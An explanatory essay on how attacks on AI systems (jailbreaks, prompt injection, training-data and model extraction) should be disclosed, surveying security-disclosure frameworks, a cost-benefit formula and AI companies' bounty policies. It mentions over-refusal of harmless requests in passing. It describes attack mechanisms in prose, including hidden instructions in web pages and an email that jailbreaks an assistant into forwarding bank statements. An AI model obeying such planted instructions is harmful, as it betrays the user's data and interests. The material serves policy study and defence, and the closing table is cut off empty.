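# Who is harmed and who gains when attacks on AI systems are published: jailbreaks, prompt injection, training-data extraction and model extraction

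## The four kinds of attack and the ways a flaw can be disclosed

An attack on an AI system is a way of making it do something that its developer or user did not want. The best-known attacks target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models increasingly read email, browse the web or run code on a person's behalf. Academics, hobbyists and security firms look for such attacks, and whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Software security has had customs for that decision since the late 1980s, but they suit some attacks on AI much better than others, largely because different attacks harm different people.

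The model provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer builds a product on it, say a bank's help desk or an email assistant, and the end user is the person who uses that product. An attack can also harm people outside these groups, such as those who wrote text the provider trained the model on, or those who receive a fraudulent message that someone else used the model to write.

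### The four attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to block. For example, a pupil might get a rude limerick from a children's homework helper that is set never to write them, by asking it to play a pirate who speaks only in rude limericks. Providers train models to refuse such requests, and the pupil has exploited a weakness in that training rather than a bug in the program code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes two broad ways in which this training fails. A request can put the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse, as the pirate request does, or it can arrive in a form that the safety training never covered, such as a less common language.

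A jailbreak is universal if one technique unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the early example of "Do Anything Now", a passage that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. The attacker in any jailbreak is normally the customer, and anyone harmed is usually outside the conversation. It is hard to name anyone harmed by the limerick, except perhaps the provider, which might be embarrassed.

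Prompt injection works on AI systems that read material from elsewhere. The attacker puts instructions into a web page, an email or a file, and the system follows them against its user's interests. The owner of a holiday cottage might add white text to a white page, telling any AI that reads it to call the cottage the best in the village. A traveller who asks an assistant to compare cottages then gets a rigged answer. This works because the language model receives the traveller's request and the owner's page in one stream, with no separate channel for instructions. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Prompt injection can also do much more serious harm. An email assistant could forward private messages to the attacker, or send the malicious email to everyone in the user's address book.

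Language models also memorise some of the text they learn from. Training-data extraction means querying a model so that it reproduces that text. Anyone can try a mild version by typing the first lines of a famous poem and letting the model recite the rest. Typing the opening of a private document can make the model produce a phone number or an email address in the same way. According to NIST, attackers who already know more can extract more, and larger models are more prone to exact reproduction. Researchers recovered fragments of copyrighted New York Times articles by giving the model a single sentence to continue.

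Model extraction uses a model's answers to recover its parameters, the numbers set by training, or to train a copy of its abilities. For example, a student could put ten thousand emails through a paid spam filter, record each verdict and train a free filter on the results. Engineers call training one model on another's outputs distillation, an ordinary practice that becomes a form of model extraction when the original model's owner hasn't consented. NIST defines model extraction more narrowly, as recovering details of a model's architecture or parameters. According to research that NIST cites, this can't produce an exact copy, and guaranteeing even a functionally equivalent one would take a prohibitive amount of computation. Partial recovery is practical, however. Researchers with only ordinary query access to commercial language models worked out an undisclosed internal dimension and one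 layer of parameters. Model extraction deprives the provider of its investment or its secrets, and it can also help with other attacks, since someone who knows a model's parameters can search for weaknesses more efficiently.

| Attack | Attacker | Who bears the loss | Who can fix it | What the loser can do once warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The end user | Outsiders against whom the user turns the output; sometimes nobody | The provider, through training and filters; the deployer in part | Very little, since outsiders rarely know that they are targets |
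| Prompt injection | A third party who controls a page, email or file that the system reads | Usually the end user; sometimes the deployer | The provider and the deployer, each in part | A good deal: disconnect private accounts, or approve each action by hand |
| Training-data extraction | Anyone who can query the model | People and rights holders whose text the model memorised | The provider, by filtering answers or retraining | Nothing technical; they can complain, ask for removal or sue |
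| Model extraction | A customer or competitor with query access | The provider | The provider, by limiting queries and the detail of answers | Act at once, since the loser is also the fixer |

### Telling a jailbreak from a prompt injection

Many writers treat "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, notes this in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) and classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. (OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of the list in August.) Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objects to conflating the terms and titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. An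 attack is prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt from the application's developer.

Willison's test concerns how the attack works, so the untrusted text could come from anyone, including the user. NIST instead divides attacks by who supplies the text. A direct attack comes from the system's primary user. An indirect attack comes from a third party who controls something the model reads, and it often harms the primary user. NIST's division is more useful for disclosure because it determines who needs a warning. Prompt injection here means NIST's indirect kind, so a shopper who persuades a store's chatbot to ignore its developer's instructions counts as a jailbreaker, however the attack works.

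One attack can combine a jailbreak and a prompt injection. For example, a developer might tell an email assistant never to forward messages without asking. An attacker then sends the user an email with hidden text in two parts. The first part is a jailbreak, like one a user might type, that gets the model to drop the developer's rule. The second tells the model to forward the user's bank statements. NIST describes this pattern, in which attackers use jailbreaking techniques to replace the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) with their own instructions.

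This attack is a prompt injection because of how it is delivered, and its victim is the user. But the jailbreak it contains can be reused in other attacks. A researcher who publishes that wording as an amusing way to get around a chatbot's refusals may also be helping people who write malicious emails, and a company that files the report under "jailbreak" may not think to alert the users of its email product.

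### How software security handles a flaw

The oldest way to handle a flaw is to keep it secret. Security specialists call this "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtains its whole design. They concede that secrecy slows attackers down, but they object to relying on it because an attacker may find the flaw even if nobody publishes it, and because secrecy keeps other designers from learning to avoid the same mistake.

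Full disclosure means publishing every detail at once, without waiting for a fix. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, people who found flaws shared them through email lists, such as Bugtraq, and online magazines. With full disclosure, everyone at risk learns of the danger at the same time as every attacker, possibly before any defence exists.

Most of the field has settled on coordinated disclosure as a compromise. The finder tells the responsible company privately, and the company gets time to prepare a fix, called the embargo, before the flaw is published. Ninety days is a common length, but Hall and colleagues note that the proper timetable depends on the case and remains in dispute. The security firm VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, gives companies 120 days. It also reserves the firm's right to give its own customers the details before the public gets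 them, so that they can defend themselves.

Much of the custom developed around CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed flaw reports between finders and vendors since 1988 (CERT/CC, *CVD Guide*). In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had produced a patch. It could publish earlier or later if the flaw was being actively exploited, if the threat was especially serious or trivial, or if the repair required changing an established standard. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps these terms and adds that the centre will negotiate a different schedule with vendors where necessary.

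Some people thought the deadline was too slow. Allan Paller, research director of an institute for system administrators, told Government Technology that waiting for a vendor's fix helped attackers, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also thought CERT could hardly satisfy both camps, which seems fair. A deadline that applies whether or not a patch exists puts pressure on a slow vendor by exposing its users.

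When someone reports a flaw, CERT/CC generally begins by deciding whether to help. If it does, it contacts the vendor and starts planning publication, typically for 45 days after the first attempt at contact. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps develop and test patches and notify downstream vendors, meaning companies whose own products contain the faulty one. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to alert those companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder and then publishes a Vulnerability Note. CERT/CC summarizes the whole process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. Finders who fear retaliation or a lawsuit can also report anonymously, publish on their own, or ask a coordinator to relay the report without their name, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

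### Bounties, catalogue numbers and scores

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws, under rules about what they may test and what they must keep secret. The payment gives finders a reason to go to the company first. The secrecy rules can delay or prevent publication, so a bounty is not always a form of coordinated disclosure.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a known flaw in a public catalogue that dates from 1999. A hospital and its software supplier can use the number to be sure they are discussing the same flaw, and the hospital can check its machines for it. MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the catalogue, authorises other organisations to issue numbers for products within their remit and settles disputes, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System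 (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw as a number, which helps a short-staffed IT department decide what to repair first.

Some AI flaws are hard to fit into this catalogue. MITRE defines a vulnerability as a weakness whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Training-data extraction and model extraction breach confidentiality, and prompt injection can harm all three. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the system leaks no secret and keeps running, and it is debatable whether producing offensive output harms its integrity. NIST gave jailbreaks their own category, "misuse enablement", alongside the three traditional ones, and CNAS has proposed a separate severity scale for them.

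In 2024, Cattell and colleagues named only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems, apart from entries for ordinary bugs in the surrounding software. One concerned model extraction. An attacker could copy an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint by collecting many examples with the filter's scores. The remedy involved giving out less information with each answer. Researchers who got past a malware detector made by Cylance, another security company, received a Vulnerability Note from CERT but no CVE number. Cattell and colleagues concluded that AI needs its own reporting scheme, with "flaw" as a broader term than "vulnerability".

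### What the custom takes for granted

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the vendor can write a patch, that users can install it, and that the people at risk are the vendor's customers. The embargo gives the vendor time to write the patch. Publication has to follow because users will not update against a danger they have never heard of. A vendor whose own customers are in danger has a commercial reason to hurry and a way to reach them. The argument for coordinated disclosure is considerably weaker when there is no remedy. CERT/CC warns that knowledge of a flaw can increase attackers' advantage if the people running the software cannot deal with the risk.

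AI models fit the first two assumptions poorly. Cattell and colleagues point out that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that no clear line separates an exploited state from a sound one. Models also routinely make mistakes, so one spam message in the inbox doesn't prove that a filter has a flaw, but a repeatable method for getting spam through does.

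When a model runs on the provider's servers, users have nothing to install. The provider changes the model for everybody at once, which is faster than any patching campaign, so publication is no longer needed to tell users to update. However, outsiders cannot see which version they are using, and after the change they cannot reproduce the flaw to check what it was. If anyone can download the model, though, old copies stay in use on other people's machines, and the provider cannot make their owners replace them.

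Jailbreaks mainly break the assumption that the victim is the vendor's customer. Here the customer is the attacker, and the vendor has no mailing list for warning the people who might be harmed. The assumption that a flaw can be patched holds only in part. A provider can block a given wording and make the next one harder to find, but CNAS explains that training gives a model only an approximate boundary between what it answers and what it refuses, and that some part of this boundary always remains exploitable.

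The victim of a prompt injection is usually a user of the product, which largely fits the disclosure custom, but a patch does not reliably remove the flaw. Providers and deployers can make injections succeed less often, but NIST judges that current mitigations do not fully protect against all attack techniques. It suggests that designers build applications assuming that injections are possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. A 90-day embargo can therefore end with the weakness still in place, and users will have kept connecting their mailboxes to the product in the meantime.

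None of the three assumptions holds for training-data extraction. The person whose address is extracted may never have used the product or heard of the company, and has no fix to install. The provider can block the query that exposed the text, but the text remains in the model. Retraining from scratch or from an earlier saved state is the more reliable way to remove it. NIST notes that methods that need less computation offer weaker privacy guarantees.

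In model extraction the vendor is the victim, which again breaks the third assumption. The vendor has reason to act without a publication deadline, and its customers have no patch to install and little to fear from the copying. It can limit queries or return less detail, though NIST cautions that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around such limits.

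## How to work out who gains from publishing an attack

Publishing an attack gives attackers and defenders the same information at the same time. The public gains on balance if defenders can do more with that information than attackers can, or if publication has other benefits that outweigh the attackers' advantage. Scholars of law, politics and economics have studied this trade-off for over twenty years, mostly for ordinary software, and their conclusions depend a good deal on the kind of victim they had in mind.

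### When disclosure helps security

The legal scholar Peter Swire thought that disclosure helps security in some circumstances and harms it in others, so both the computer security saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" can be right. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he reduced the question to two quantities: how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to repair the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Rating each quantity low or high gives four cases.

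| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: programmers publish their code, and outsiders point out the bugs | Information sharing: companies warn each other about an attack but don't tell the public |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: everyone concerned can already look the fact up | Military: an army publishes the location of its land mines |

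Swire then argued that computer security so often falls outside the military case because secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers who walk into a hidden minefield are killed or injured finding out where it is. A hacker can try a firewall thousands of times, lose almost nothing, and record what gets through. Attackers can test mass-market software and encryption methods in the same way. *Security by Obscurity*, a response from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, summarises his point that secrecy makes more sense when probing a system is impossible, expensive or pointless.

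Probing a chatbot usually takes little effort. A pupil who wants rude limericks from a homework helper can rephrase the request all evening, and the provider can only slow the pupil down, for instance by closing the account. On Swire's reasoning, silence about a chatbot's weakness therefore delays attackers less than silence about a minefield. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result with a mathematical game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. A vendor discloses a flaw by releasing the update that repairs it, and each user decides whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing it. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search with little effort for flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. If searching takes a lot of effort, disclosure may reveal a flaw that the hacker would never have found.

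According to Swire, advocates of open source assume that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, leads to better-designed defences, and spreads those defences to others who need them. He thought secrecy was often more useful than these advocates admitted, because one or more of these assumptions regularly fails.

He concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, when nobody can inform the friendly ones without also informing the hostile ones, and when no chain of command can order them to install a defence. An AI email assistant fits these conditions rather well. It may have millions of users, some of them may be thieves, and the provider can't order any of them to protect themselves. If a researcher publishes a prompt injection that works on the assistant, the honest users can at least disconnect their mailboxes.

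Swire's defenders can act on what they learn, whether they run the system or depend on it. This is a poor description of the people whom jailbreaks harm. Suppose a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners. A pensioner who receives one has no account with the chatbot's provider and no setting to change, so publication has to help him through somebody else, most likely the provider.

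### Why AI may differ from software

In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It released the model in stages instead and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

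Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had adopted the conclusions of computer security along with its vocabulary. They were writing about AI research that people could use to harm others, such as work on text generators, rather than attacks on AI systems. But a published jailbreak can have much the same effect on a smaller scale, because it gives people a capability that the provider had tried to withhold.

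Their framework begins with what attackers gain. Publication does little for attackers who would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from each other, or for people who can't understand or apply it. It most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. How many people are in this zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A jailbreak published as text to copy and paste requires almost no skill, so it helps even people who could never have written one. A general description of why the jailbreak works would help fewer people, mostly those with some experience. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend comparing the available forms of disclosure, from basic insights to ready-made tools, rather than only comparing publication with silence.

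Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse, sometimes given by researchers, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask instead what policy the whole field should adopt. Otherwise ten groups could each publish on the grounds that the other nine were about to. But a single researcher can't set policy for the field, and if the other nine really are going to publish next week, one group that holds back protects people for only a week.

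On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a solution exists, and how hard it would be to get that solution to everyone who needs it. The last two factors favour defenders of software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

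Publishing an attack helps defenders much less when the flaw is in a lock. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the building's master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A design for a uranium centrifuge is an even clearer case, because it would help a country build a bomb but would not help its neighbour protect itself.

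Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied a similar question about governments that hold information useful to terrorists. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, the decision to disclose depends on how likely the terrorists are to have the information already and whether the government can use openness to find and fix its weaknesses.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to resemble locks more than software because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring people's calls and flagging innocent ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. The team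 behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them. This is a reason not to give everyone access to a detector.

Large technology companies will often have to build the defences, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these companies employ many AI researchers. The companies are therefore the defenders most likely to have found the problem already, so they learn less from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

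This conclusion only partly applies to jailbreaks. The fraudster's letters to pensioners exploit two weaknesses. The first is in the chatbot's safety training and filters, which the provider can usually change centrally. Shevlane and Dafoe count this central control as an advantage for defenders. The second is that people trust a well-written letter, which is as hard to change as their trust in a familiar voice. Publishing the jailbreak may help with the first weakness but will do almost nothing about the second. If the fraudster uses a downloaded model, the provider can't fix that copy, and the pensioners' only protection is their own scepticism.

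The victim Shevlane and Dafoe have in mind is thus a member of the public who can't easily stop doing whatever makes the attack possible. Their framework also covers only security, leaving out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of open research, and they warn against basing publication policy on security alone. A researcher who applied the framework to the homework helper would count any harm from the rude limericks but not the pupil's enjoyment of them.

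### How long a vendor should have

Neither framework specifies how long a finder should wait before publishing. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats this as an economic problem in which a vendor decides when to release a patch and a planner acting in the public interest decides how long to keep the flaw secret. CERT/CC, with its 45-day rule, is the obvious example of such a planner.

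Arora and colleagues found that the vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society. The vendor pays the whole cost of hurrying, but its customers bear most of the cost of delay. For example, suppose postponing a patch by a month saves a vendor $30,000 in overtime, while attacks during that month cost its customers $100,000. If the customers pass a tenth of their loss on to the vendor by cancelling contracts, the vendor saves $30,000 by waiting and loses only $10,000. It therefore waits, although society as a whole is $70,000 worse off.

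A deadline can make hurrying cheaper for the vendor than waiting. If the planner will publish at the start of that month, and publication would raise the customers' losses to $500,000, the vendor's one-tenth share becomes $50,000. In the model, the planner therefore shortens the period of secrecy to get the patch out sooner, and sometimes the patch and the disclosure arrive together. When this works, the customers benefit from the threat of publication without suffering the attacks that an unpatched disclosure would have caused.

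Arora and colleagues found that a longer period of secrecy does not always lead a vendor to produce a better patch. They also considered workarounds, which are steps some users can take before a patch exists, such as switching off the faulty feature. Workarounds give the planner more leverage and justify a shorter period of secrecy. However, they can leave society worse off, because users who protect themselves may harm those who can't.

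This assumes that the victim is a customer who will eventually receive a patch and whose losses matter at least somewhat to the vendor. Jailbreaks weaken both parts of the assumption. The pensioners have no contract to cancel, so their losses may not affect the provider unless journalists, courts or regulators take an interest. An outside deadline is therefore more useful, because the provider has less reason to hurry. But nobody knows how to write a complete patch, so a deadline can at most hasten a partial defence.

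### A formula for gains and losses

The following formula is a new and deliberately simple way to add up the considerations these authors raise. All the numbers in the example are invented.

**B = T[sNm + u − (1 − s)kqh] + F − C**

B is the net benefit of publishing an attack now rather than keeping it secret until there is a fix. The expression in square brackets is the gain or loss for each month that the attack is public and still works.

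| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Months from publication to a fix | Left open |
| N | People exposed to the attack | 1,000,000 |
| s | Share of them who protect themselves once told | 0.1 |
| m | Average monthly loss per person to attackers who already know the method | $0.50 |
| u | Monthly value of the published method to legitimate users | 0 |
| k | Attackers who learn the method only from the publication | 50 |
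| q | Successful attacks per month by each new attacker, if nobody protects themselves | 0.5 |
| h | Harm from each successful attack | $1,000 |
| F | Value of a fix that comes sooner or reaches more products because of the publication | 0 |
| C | Cost to legitimate users if the provider tightens its filters afterwards | 0 |

Suppose the attack is a prompt injection that steals money through an AI email assistant with a million users. Thieves already use it, and they steal an average of 50 cents per user each month, though most users lose nothing and a few lose a lot. After a researcher publishes the method, a tenth of the users disconnect their bank emails from the assistant. These 100,000 people save an average of 50 cents each per month, so sNm is $50,000 a month.

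Fifty new thieves also learn the method from the publication. Each would normally manage one theft every two months, so together they would commit 25 a month at $1,000 each, or $25,000. But a tenth of their potential victims are now out of reach, so the expected loss falls to $22,500. Subtracting this from $50,000 leaves a gain of $27,500 a month.

Suppose that nobody can protect themselves, as with the letters to pensioners. Then s is zero, so the warning prevents no losses and the new attackers cause their full $25,000 of harm. The gain of $27,500 a month becomes a loss of $25,000, even though the attackers are the same. With these numbers, publication breaks even when just under 5 percent of the people exposed protect themselves. As long as u, F and C are zero, the break-even share is kqh/(Nm + kqh).

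If potential victims can't act on a warning, only F or u can justify publication. If the fix for the fraudulent letters takes three months after publication, the new fraudsters will do $75,000 of harm in that time, so F has to be worth more than that. This is possible if the publication embarrasses a slow provider into acting, or if other providers find the same weakness in their own models. The benefit to honest users, u, could also offset the harm. Over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, gives these users a reason to want jailbreaks. If 50,000 of them each valued a jailbreak at 50 cents a month, u would exactly offset the $25,000 of monthly harm. C subtracts from these benefits if the provider responds with stricter filters that block still more harmless requests.

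The formula also shows when an embargo helps. If the finder waits and publishes on the day of the fix, T is zero and the bracket drops out. Waiting is better if the bracket is negative, provided that the provider fixes the flaw just as quickly without public pressure. For the email assistant the bracket is positive, and a three-month embargo costs users $82,500. This was in effect Alan Paller's complaint about CERT's 45 days. His complaint is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw. If no attackers were using the email assistant's flaw, m would be zero and publishing the attack would cost users $22,500 a month. CERT/CC likewise publishes sooner when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw.

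When no fix exists, T has no natural end, but multiplying the bracket by three months or by thirty doesn't change its sign. Whether publishing the attack does net good or net harm each month, an embargo only postpones that effect. A delay can still be worthwhile if somebody uses it to change one of the terms inside the bracket. For example, the maker of the email assistant could use the time to add a simple switch that disconnects bank emails, so that more people would protect themselves once told.

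A researcher can also change these terms by choosing what to publish. Suppose she warns users of the email assistant that thieves can use it to steal from them, but leaves out the method. Because the warning is less convincing, 8 percent of users might protect themselves instead of 10 percent, but only five new thieves might work out the method. The users save $40,000 a month, the new thieves take $2,300, and the net gain is $37,700. With these numbers, the vaguer warning is better than either full publication or silence.

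### Where the formula breaks down

The hardest number to estimate is probably k, the number of attackers who learn the method only from the publication. In the email example, publication is worthwhile if 111 thieves learn the method this way and harmful if 112 do. Nobody can count them that precisely, because thieves don't disclose which methods they already know.

When Swire's paper first circulated, the security specialist Adam Shostack objected in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that it is harder than Swire allowed to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack. He added that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. They may assume, for instance, that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Shostack also described three markets for information about flaws: a public one, a restricted one in which organisations share warnings under controlled conditions, and an underground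 one. It is hard to know how well the underground market works, so it is also hard to know how many attackers would have bought or traded the method anyway. In a reply below the post, Swire agreed that attackers' learning is often hard to estimate.

Some evidence comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Earlier attacks are serious when a patch is coming, because they hit people who haven't installed it yet. If no patch is coming, the timing matters less than the total, so the result is less alarming for flaws that can't be fixed. It is uncertain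 whether jailbreaks and prompt injections follow the same pattern, because attackers can use them without the technical skill that many software flaws require.

Attackers can take up a published method much faster in individual cases than they do on average. In December 2025, attackers used publicly available code to exploit React2Shell, a flaw that let them run their own programs on other people's web servers. They targeted more than fifty organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. The episode doesn't show how many of them would have written the code themselves, which we need to know to estimate k.

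AI may be changing k. Mythos, an Anthropic model, is good at finding software flaws. In a 2026 post about it, Schneier on Security, the blog of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, predicted more danger in the short term, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, but expected AI to favour defenders in the long term. If AI helps attackers find more flaws themselves, fewer of them will depend on publications, so k will fall, and m, the losses caused by attackers who already know a method, will rise. Both changes strengthen the case for warning people who can protect themselves.

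The formula is of little use when h is enormous. Suppose a jailbreak might help someone build a weapon that would do $10 billion of damage, and reading about the jailbreak wouldn't help anyone protect themselves. If each of fifty new attackers had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given month, the expected loss would be $500,000 a month. With a chance of one in a hundred million, it would be $5,000. No experiment can distinguish between these two probabilities, yet the decision could easily depend on which is right. An average is also a poor way to describe a disaster that will probably never happen but that nobody could undo. For jailbreaks of this kind, it's more sensible to ask whether the method gives real help with a weapon, and to keep it from the public if it does.

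Even a reliable total doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the email example, 100,000 people each save 50 cents a month, while 22 or 23 others each lose $1,000. The savers could in theory compensate the victims and still gain overall, but nobody will collect the money. The savers are also the people who read security warnings and know how to change a setting, so the new thefts fall on those who don't.

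The true total may also be lower than $27,500, for two reasons. First, disconnecting bank emails is a nuisance. If users value avoiding that nuisance at 30 cents a month, each gains only 20 cents by disconnecting them, and publication causes a net loss of $2,500 a month. Second, thieves who can no longer exploit some mailboxes may turn to the others, which is one way the workarounds that Arora and colleagues studied could harm people who can't use them.

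The formula adds up the losses of everyone affected, but the company that receives a report has interests of its own. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later paper by Swire, separates two motives for secrecy: protecting a system from attackers and protecting a business from competitors. A provider that asks a researcher to keep quiet may have either motive, or both. The harm the fifty new thieves would do is a good reason for the researcher to agree, while sparing the provider embarrassment before a product launch is a much weaker one.

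## Which attacks AI companies agree to receive reports about

Many AI companies have no way for researchers to report attacks to them, and those that do tend to accept reports about some kinds of attack and reject reports about others.

### A survey of 264 companies

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories such as coding assistants and data science platforms. To find each company's disclosure policy, they searched bounty platforms, search engines and the company's own website. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36 percent), and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

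The researchers divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 units, each expressing one idea, and sorted the units by theme. To check that the themes were clear, two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 randomly chosen units. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), but the first author then sorted the other 322 units alone.

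| Kind of flaw | Mentions in policies | Mentions that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a confident false answer) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the policies' mentions of each flaw, so they exclude companies that never mention it. They also rest on very few cases. If two of the eight refusals of jailbreaks had been acceptances, jailbreaking would have the same rate as harmful output. Piao and colleagues give 42 percent for harmful output and 17 percent for hallucination in some places, but their counts support 45 and 14 percent. The abstract published by the USENIX Security conference, titled *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, has the same headline figures for companies. It differs mainly in the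 comparison material, which it gives as 320 AI incidents and 260 articles. Piao and colleagues selected these from the 1,130 incidents and 359 articles given in the latest version.

The study does not list training-data extraction separately. The closest categories are data leakage, which policies accepted in four of six mentions, and inference attacks, which they accepted in four of five.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies specify which AI flaws they want to hear about or at least offer a separate address for them. Another 115 are "silent": they accept reports of flaws but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are called "restrictive", but that label is too harsh for most of them. Only seven, including Tripadvisor, explicitly refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no reporting channel. Silent companies don't necessarily refuse AI reports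 either. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched one that let attackers run code through a prompt injection.

Companies that make their own models do better than the rest. Of these companies, 48 percent mention AI flaws. Only 8 percent have no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of companies that sell data science platforms.

### What six large companies accept

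OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It accepts prompt injections in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf), as long as the attack works at least half the time. An email that hijacks one agent in five would not qualify, although sending it to ten thousand users could hijack two thousand agents. The bounty also accepts flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. It excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for jailbreaks on subjects such as biological risks. As of July 2024, OpenAI's separate security bounty said it might reward academic work on the disclosure of training data or model weights "in some very limited cases".

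Anthropic's May 2026 policy limits its public bounty to its infrastructure and code. The policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but gives an email address for reporting them. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic runs separate programmes for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks and for those involving biological threats, the latter under a non-disclosure agreement.

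Google accepts reports of some prompt injections but not others, depending on what the attack does. When it opened an AI bounty in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections as content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But it pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, which a prompt injection can do. Theft of model parameters also qualifies. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* has a separate entry for training-data extraction. However, Google (2023) excluded cases where a product returns text that appears to be copyrighted, and sent those reports elsewhere.

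Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). SpaceXAI instead asks people to email it about "model issues". Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

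Piao and colleagues report that Microsoft and Google were the first to explicitly accept reports of model extraction, in 2023. ThreatCluster, a security news site, reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all paid researchers for attacks that hijacked the companies' agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to steal access keys. Anthropic paid $100, the same amount its policy sets for reports that only lead it to update its documentation.

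In the table, a dash means that the sources in that row don't give the company's position.

| Company | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Training-data extraction | Model extraction | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
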